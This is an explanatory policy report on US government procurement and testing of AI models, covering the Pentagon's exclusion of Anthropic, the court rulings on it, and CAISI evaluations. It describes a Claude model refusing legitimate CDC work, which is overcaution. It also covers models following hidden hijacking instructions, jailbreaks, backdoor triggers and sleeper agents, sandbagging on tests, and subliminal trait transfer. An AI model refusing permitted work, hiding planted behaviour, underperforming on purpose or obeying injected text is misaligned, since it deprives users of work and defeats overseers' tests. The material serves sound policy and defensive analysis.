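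A ban on all Chinese models would stop an agency from replacing DeepSeek with Qwen. The translation tool in the invented example would also become a problem. The Council, which has produced few orders, would not have to build a separate case against every Chinese developer. But the ban would also cover models that nobody had examined, including ones that run safely on isolated machines. Agencies and their suppliers would lose some good, cheap options. The highest-ranked American open-weight model stood tenth in the ranking that the House committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

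The same lack of information about components would hinder enforcement. An earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act of 2025, would have had the Council keep a database of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*. Officials could check a supplier's declaration against such a database, but it would not identify a renamed Qwen derivative inside an American product. The House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and also to create the provenance standard and bill of materials. Without those records, a wider ban would depend mostly on suppliers' honesty.

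The administration is considering a milder measure, which would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried in The Standard, *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Disclosure would not remove a risky model, but an official screening a vendor would know it was there. This might be more useful to the official than a ban, since a company that expects to lose a contract over its base model has a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

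Any of these rules would also need a test for when a model stops counting as Chinese. Composer 2, for example, began as Kimi K2.5, which an American company then trained further for programming. If Congress covers every descendant of a Chinese model, it may catch software that has changed a great deal. Exempting models after enough retraining would require Congress to define how much is enough, and retraining may not remove a hidden behaviour.

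## Setting contract terms, and what happens when a vendor refuses them

Anthropic had passed the Pentagon's security screening before the Pentagon excluded it over contract terms. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and the Pentagon raised no supply chain concern about it until late February 2026. By March 3, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had formally declared Anthropic's products a risk to national security.

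### Five terms that decide who controls the model

An agency buying an AI model has to settle what it may use the model for, who controls updates, who can see the agency's data, which companies act as intermediaries between it and the vendor, and how it can leave the contract.

Vendors limit uses by writing a usage policy or by training the model to refuse. In an emergency, an official can override a written limit and deal with the legal dispute later, but nobody can override a refusal trained into the model. Anthropic's written policy for military customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks a target without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see how the department used the model.

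The main alternative is a clause that allows any lawful use. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to include this clause in every contract for AI services. It leaves the limits to statutes, courts and the department's own rules. A military has good reason to want this, since a commander can't stop to consult a supplier's policy during an operation. But the vendor has to rely on laws that Congress mostly wrote before anyone could search millions of people's records with a language model.

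Control of updates depends largely on where the model runs. Claude Gov, the version of Claude on the department's systems, was static. Anthropic could not change it or shut it down remotely. To replace it, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers tested before approving. A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can change it overnight. The contract for such a service should fix the version, require notice and testing before any change, and keep the old version available for some months. It also needs an exception for urgent security repairs, so that a known vulnerability doesn't stay open while officials wait for test results.

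In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, published a draft clause on safeguarding AI systems. Under the draft, the government would own what its staff typed into a model and the model's output, and the vendor could not train on either. The contractor would be responsible for the companies that supply its product's models, and the government could use the system for any lawful purpose. Because the draft is not binding, officials still have to check which data terms each contract contains.

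Keeping the vendor away from the data protected military secrets, but it also prevented Anthropic from looking for spies among the users, as it does among its commercial customers. Software on Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts, so the department had to look for spies itself.

Subcontracting complicates all of these terms. Much of Claude's military use ran through partners such as Palantir, which had accepted Anthropic's usage policy. The department was therefore subject to limits that its suppliers had agreed among themselves. An agency can avoid this by requiring its main contractor to pass the government's terms down to the model company and to disclose any policy that conflicts with them.

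An agency can leave a vendor more easily if it prepares from the start. It needs its prompts, test results and training examples in a form that another model can use, and the right to keep running the old model during the move. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department change vendors. Even so, Hegseth allowed up to six months for the change.

### What NSPM-11 requires

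The White House issued NSPM-11 three months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, and two of the memorandum's rules deal with similar disputes. According to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft, section 2(c) requires agencies to guarantee, by contract or other means, that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval.

A contract alone can't guarantee this, because it only gives the government a claim against a vendor that has already broken its promise. The "other means", such as running the model on servers the vendor can't log in to, probably matter more. The rule also covers only fielded systems, so a vendor could train a model to refuse certain tasks, tell the agency about the refusals, and deliver it without breaking the rule.

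Section 3(b) concerns companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* quotes the instruction to end their contracts "for default or for convenience", as far as the law permits. Termination for default requires a failure to perform and can leave the vendor paying for its replacement. Termination for convenience requires no fault, and the government normally pays for the work done. If a vendor has kept every promise in its contract but officials consider its record of conduct contrary to policy, an agency would have to end the contract for convenience.

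### How the talks with Anthropic broke down

In the autumn of 2025, the department and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked for permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Better test results might have answered the argument about reliability, but they would not have removed this objection.

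Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, later said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control beyond its usage policy. Still, if the department had to call Anthropic before it could use Claude in an emergency, Michael's practical objection was fair.

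The dispute worsened when an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports, which Anthropic put before the court, identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the model's abilities, the law or the morality of the raid. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

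On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the Act is for companies the country can't do without. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with it.

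Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum only afterwards, on March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its letters, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In the email, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, Michael asked for only one more change, from "only as permitted under" to "in accordance with". The change matters because the first phrase arguably rules out anything the law doesn't expressly allow. Still, it is odd that the government was negotiating wording with a company it had just called an unacceptable threat.

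### What contractors had to stop doing

The government had taken four separate measures, and many companies could not tell which of them applied.

| Measure | Who had to stop using or dealing with Anthropic | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | Every federal agency | Permanent injunction against agencies carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Every company doing business with the military, even for unrelated work | Covered by the same injunction; the government concedes the boycott had no basis in statute |
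| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Suppliers to the department's national security systems | Vacated by the California court |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The department, and contractors in their work for it | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

A consulting firm might use Claude to write Army logistics software, process claims for the Department of Agriculture and advise a bank. Hegseth's post, taken literally, covered all three jobs, while the § 4713 exclusion applies only to the Army work. But if the same programmers and software serve all three clients, the firm may find it safer to drop Claude entirely.

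Some companies did react that way. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for Food and Drug Administration work unrelated to defence. Trade associations told the California court that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray".

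Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. These estimates came from a party to the litigation and were never fully tested, because Judge Rita Lin of the California court blocked three of the four measures on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the fourth, the § 4713 exclusion. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, but had not yet ruled on whether the exclusion was lawful. MeriTalk reported that they gave more weight to the department's need to secure AI during an active military conflict.

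Since then, contractors have been able to use Claude for most customers but not in Pentagon work. The department's March 5 instructions gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The ban mostly affects contractors through the standard FASCSA clause, changes to individual contracts, and letters asking them to certify that they don't use Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) warns that the letters vary. How far the ban covers back-office software is as unclear as it is for DeepSeek. A contractor that signs a broad certification may promise more than the law requires.

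### The two supply chain statutes

Hegseth used two laws that give the danger similar names but define it differently. Congress passed the older one, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after worrying in 2010 that a globalised technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the 2018 FASCSA.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of War | The head of an agency |
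| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data on it |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
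| Notice to the company | Not required by the statute | Required beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Court | Anthropic sued in a federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Under § 3252, the Secretary must also tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Lawfare points out that this law operates entirely within the Pentagon and bars court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision. The government disclosed its reasons here, so Anthropic could sue.

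Unlike the process behind the DeepSeek orders, Section 4713 lets an agency head act without a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council. Hegseth found that the matter was urgent, which let him exclude Anthropic before hearing its reply.

An agency that only wants a different product needs neither law. The department can decline to renew a contract or end one for convenience. The two statutes add the power to keep a company's products out of other contractors' work, and a public finding that those products endanger national security.

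### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Much of her reasoning concerned a technical mistake in Michael's memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it had no access to deployed models, and the government offered none to the contrary. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivery. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

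The department's remaining claim was that it could no longer trust the company. Lin held that § 3252 applies to covert acts such as sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. She saw no evidence linking Anthropic's open refusal to a secret plan to damage its own product.

The department had also skipped required steps. Its regulations required the Under Secretary for Intelligence to provide the risk assessment, but Michael provided it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth stated that no milder measure was available, but the record contains no discussion of one, and he did not address the subject in his letters to Congress. These failures would matter even if Anthropic had been a real danger, because the procedure exists to stop an angry negotiator from deciding alone what counts as a threat.

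Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and by giving it no chance to respond before imposing the penalties. On the question of punishment, she relied heavily on the government's own words. Michael had written that the risk increased when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance. She ruled against Anthropic only on its separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and on some claims involving agencies that had done little or nothing. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she made her March injunction permanent, though the injunction doesn't require anyone to buy Claude.

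### The D.C. Circuit's 2–1 ruling

Four weeks later, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas began by noting that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Those refusals had stopped government users more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation then left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

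The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control. On that reading, a company manipulates a model by training it to refuse a task, whatever the company's reasons. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". He also accepted that the California court could reasonably find no bad motive, but said § 3252 is narrower because it uses the words "adversary" and "subvert".

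The majority allowed Hegseth to choose a clean break over milder measures such as a slow review of every system that used Claude. It excused the lack of advance notice because the department had to act quickly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges pointed to the Iran war, which began within days of the dispute. The judges also considered the omission harmless because a reply from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

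That may be true. The department learned that its main technical fear was unfounded and kept the exclusion anyway. But this also supports the suspicion that Hegseth had chosen the outcome before anyone wrote down the reasons. Under the majority's approach, an official who is certain enough can make a company's right to reply worthless.

The two courts also disagreed about speech, and the wording of the statutes can't explain that. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term. That inference is reasonable, because the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and the department kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. But it is hard to reconcile with a risk memorandum that listed the company's conduct in the press as increasing the risk.

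Katsas and Lin also described the model differently. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Lin had found that the two disputed limits existed only as written terms. Both can be correct if Anthropic could not enforce the limits on the Claude already in use but could train them into the next one. The clearest refusal in the record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a Claude model can refuse legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence about how the military version would behave.

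In her dissent, Henderson relied on the common rule of interpretation that a general term at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it. Since "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious functions, she would limit it to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now threaten any contractor that enforces a restriction the Secretary dislikes, even if the restriction is lawful and applied in good faith.

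The majority can reasonably reply that Congress put "maliciously" next to one verb and could have put it next to all of them. But the majority's contrast between the two statutes is weaker than it looks, because "any person" widens who might cause harm, for instance to a supplier's disgruntled employee, without necessarily widening what counts as harm. And if every deliberate design choice is a manipulation, Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the legislative record supports a different reading from the dictionary on which the majority relied.

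Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to reconsider. It argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, as Foretek reported. Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to predict from, but the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances.

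### Is control a risk without malice?

From a commander's point of view, the government is right that a vendor's motive doesn't matter much. A targeting system that stops working because its maker objects on ethical grounds is as useless at that moment as one sabotaged by an enemy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, puts the argument in terms of uncertainty. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but says the courts should give more weight to the problem of a vendor that supplies critical technology while reserving control over lawful military uses.

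Testing may not remove that uncertainty. No tester can try every situation a model will face in a war, so a refusal might appear only in conditions that nobody tested. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies equally to the models that replaced Claude, so the department needs some reason beyond opacity to single out one company.

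Anthropic responds in its brief that Hegseth "did not discover malicious code, hidden access, or covert ties to a foreign adversary", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026). The company had also stated its two limits openly, which matters because a buyer can plan around a limit it knows about. The Pentagon could have kept Claude for translation and logistics and used another model for weapons.

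The government's best reply is that if the department simply stopped buying from Anthropic, a subcontractor's product could still contain Claude, and officials might not know. A formal exclusion solves that problem. But Michael's memorandum never mentioned the problem, and an agency could deal with much of it by requiring contractors to disclose their models and get approval for sensitive uses.

A vendor's power over its product is therefore a risk even when the vendor means well, and an agency would be careless to ignore it. But it doesn't follow that this power alone should justify exclusion on national security grounds. Nearly every technology company can alter or withhold what it sells. If the definition covers all of them, it doesn't help distinguish dangerous suppliers from safe ones, and officials can choose which to exclude. The requirement to consider milder measures could still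 have limited that discretion, but the majority accepted a short assertion that none would work.

### What the ruling means for other vendors

The trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Lawyers have since been working out which other companies might qualify. The entries below apply each reading of § 4713 to common features of commercial technology. The case before the court involved only trained refusals, so the other entries are predictions.

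| What the vendor can do | Majority's reading | Dissent's reading | A milder remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model to refuse tasks, and say so | Covered | Not covered | List the refusals in the contract and test for them |
| Hide a refusal or a back door | Covered | Covered | Probably none, if officials find one |
| Push updates to a system in use | Probably covered | Covered only if the purpose is hostile or deceptive | Government approval before installation |
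| Cut off access over an unpaid bill | Arguably covered | Not covered | A notice period and continued service during disputes |
| Forbid a use on paper, with no way to enforce it | Unclear | Not covered | Renegotiate, or buy elsewhere |

National Law Review gives updates and unpaid bills as examples. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also asks whether a logistics company would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. That seems unlikely, because § 4713 covers information technology, not services in general. It would more likely apply to a company that withheld its logistics software for the same reason.

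The ruling affects other AI companies most. A company that runs its model in the cloud, as OpenAI does for the department, may have more day-to-day influence over the model than Anthropic had over the static copies of Claude. OpenAI does not appear to be in danger of exclusion, since the department wants its product. But that depends on the department's goodwill. Under the majority's reading, a later secretary who disliked one of OpenAI's safeguards could use the same power to exclude it.

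Vendors can reduce the risk by delivering fixed copies of their models that the government runs itself, and by agreeing in writing on which changes need approval. Both steps fit NSPM-11. Vendors can also accept any lawful use, as the department now demands, but this does not settle what happens when a model trained to be cautious refuses a lawful request.

The worst way for vendors to respond would be to disclose less. Anthropic told its customer what its model was not fit to do, and the government used the company's limits and its ability to enforce them as evidence against it. A rival with the same doubts about autonomous weapons might reasonably leave those doubts out of its emails. An official vetting that rival would find it more agreeable but know less about its product.

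## Testing a model before it is released or bought

An official can test a model for limits that its vendor may have kept quiet about. Several US agencies already do this, and in June 2026 President Trump assigned the NSA to decide which new models are good enough at hacking for the government to want an early look. Nearly all of this testing measures what a model can do. It is much worse at detecting whether someone has tampered with the model, which a counterintelligence officer would also want to know.

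### How a government test works

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, does most of the testing that the public can read about. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body. It now calls the center CAISSI, because a presidential order told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA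 Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.)

The kind of access evaluators have to a model affects the result. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a refusal to write an attack doesn't show whether the model could have written one. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights, which the Chinese company Z.ai publishes, and ran them on its own servers. It reached the American models through cloud services. To measure capabilities, it used versions of three American models without their usual external filters, but with their trained refusals still in place. To measure safeguards, it used the versions that ordinary customers get.

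An official reading a score needs to know whether the model was tested with its filters on, because a test without filters is more useful for judging what a thief could do with stolen weights, and one with filters for judging what a customer could do with an account.

Testers then choose what to measure. One of CAISI's hacking tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The scoring scale runs from crashing the software to running any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available marks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 41% and GLM-5.2 earned 21%.

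In another test, HijackEval, the model works in a simulated office. The evaluators hide instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document, and check whether the model carries them out. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available attack they tried. When they used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

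GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. A hacker who leaves out the malicious purpose would have little trouble getting its help, much like the group that told Claude it was doing defensive testing.

These scores have no pass mark, so someone still has to decide how much hacking ability is too much. In its published reports, CAISI mostly avoids that decision by comparing models with each other. It also has no power to stop a release. Under the agreements, officials from other agencies can join an evaluation and comment through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and the developer can use the findings to improve its product.

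### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI's best-known public test compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

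- **Performance.** The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- **Hijacking.** Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions.
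- **Jailbreaking.** With a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- **Propaganda.** The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The jailbreaking result is the easiest to interpret because it includes both rates. The hijacking result is only a ratio, which would be the same whether American agents obeyed 1% of malicious instructions and DeepSeek's obeyed 12%, or American agents obeyed 5% and DeepSeek's obeyed 60%. A buyer would treat those two situations very differently.

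Ticong (2025) noted in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's own service. That is the right test for an agency planning to host the model. It is less informative about DeepSeek's app, which may have extra filters, and it doesn't show where the app sends users' data, one of the main reasons for the later legal ban. None of the headline findings concerns deliberate tampering either. An agent that is badly defended can be easy to hijack even if its developer planted nothing.

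Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The results are better evidence for the first claim than for the second, and some were soon out of date. By the spring of 2026, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. GLM-5.2's results on hijacking also suggest that Chinese models need not share the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek. An official should look for a test of the version being sold, since last year's test may cover one that is no longer available.

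### From scores to a ranking

In the V4 evaluation, CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. To get there it borrowed a method from school examinations, called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

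A model has an even chance of solving a task when its capability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts capability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance.

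A single overall score doesn't show how a model's skills differ. GLM-5.2 was about level with a December 2025 model overall, but its hacking ability matched a February 2026 model's. An official worried about cyberattacks should look at the hacking comparison.

The V4 evaluation is also a good reason not to rely on a vendor's own scores. DeepSeek's published results put V4 level with American models about two months old. When CAISI ran GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek may have chosen tests on which V4 does well, or its training data may have contained some of the public questions. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made V4 look bad.

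### Looking for tampering

Evaluators testing a model's capabilities choose the tasks and try to get the best performance they can, while those testing for tampering search for planted behaviour that may appear only under conditions they don't know about.

An agency can easily detect some tampering by comparing a cryptographic hash of a model's files with the hash of the version that evaluators tested. A hash is a short string calculated from the files, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight, so the comparison shows whether someone swapped or edited the files on the way to the agency. It does not detect corrupted training data, because the tested version would already be compromised and the hashes would match.

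An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to corrupt a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. These documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

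A foreign service could put 250 documents on the web. But making a model produce gibberish is crude sabotage, and 13 billion parameters is small for a modern model. The experiment doesn't show that an attacker could plant something subtler in a frontier model, or that it would survive later training.

Older evidence suggests that some planted behaviour survives safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts that provoked it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

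An evaluator is very unlikely to find a trigger by chance. If the trigger is three particular words in order, from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million tests a day would take more than 300,000 years. Researchers were able to find programming flaws in some Chinese models when prompts touched on politically sensitive subjects because they had a good idea of which subjects to try.

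Evaluators can find hidden problems much more easily when they have access to more than the model's answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded it, then gave four teams three days to work out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Four teams are a small sample, and real evaluators wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

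A model could also deliberately do badly on a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. This would matter for any rule that applies only to models above a certain score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which one team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried to identify those. The second team couldn't do so reliably. A little extra training on a correct example restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. No public evidence suggests that a developer has used sandbagging to avoid a government review.

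Checking training data by eye can miss traits that the data passes from one model to another. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect depended on both models starting from the same base model or a very similar one, which is common among the many products built on Qwen.

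Detection tools are improving. Microsoft researchers published a scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that is designed to recover unknown triggers from a model. The scanner needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

So far, no foreign state is publicly known to have planted a trigger in a model that the US government uses, but this is only mildly reassuring because triggers are so hard to find. An official who needs real confidence in a model has to check not only its answers but also the records of where its training data came from and who was able to change it.

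### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The government's main scheme for testing new models is about capability. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to set it up. The process works like this:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability.
2. The NSA Director decides how much ability makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
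3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone outside the company gets the model.
5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

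The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although many accounts describe them as a wait before public release. A developer that gave the government access on March 1 might release the model to its partners on March 31 and to the public later. The order sets no limit on the time between those two releases.

The order doesn't promise developers a result. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A covered model is one that performs well on the benchmarks, so there is no failing grade in the usual sense. The order also doesn't say what should happen if the government finds a model too dangerous to release.

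Giving the government a model also gives spies another place to steal it from. The order does call for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, and for limits on the model's use. Those limits matter because the NSA could use a model that finds flaws to attack systems as well as defend them.

The order also says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite the section as authority for such a requirement, but they can still use any power that another law gives them to impose one.

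### What is known of the August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and invited companies to the White House on August 4 to discuss it. An official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models it covers.

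Most of the published details come from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told the companies at the August meeting that open-weight models would be exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, adds that models under review are kept in secure environments where several officials have access, and that the developer's own employees face limits on using them for 30 days. If that is right, the review restricts a company's own use of the model as well as causing a delay.

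It is also unclear which companies take part. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that the NSA had a key role in the programme, but that its deputy director did not name the companies that had joined.

The exemption for open models probably does little harm for now. Chinese developers are unlikely to submit their models to the NSA voluntarily, and the US government can test those models as soon as they are released, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. That model's hacking ability was about four months behind that of the American frontier models the public could already use, and further behind that of Mythos. The exemption will matter more if an open model passes the NSA's threshold, because the first official test would come after the release. If that test found a serious danger, the developer could not recall weights that thousands of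 people might already have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model.

Amodei wants mandatory reviews for both open and closed models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argues that a regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it went through the process. But he is objecting to fixed rules, and a review body could update its tests without a new regulation each time.

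### The case for secrecy and the case against it

A Semafor column defends keeping the framework unpublished on the grounds that there isn't much to hide yet. Its columnist argues that nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, so the purpose of the tests is to give the government a head start on what is coming. A government would want to keep what it learned private anyway if it helped with cyber operations. The column concedes the objection that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods.

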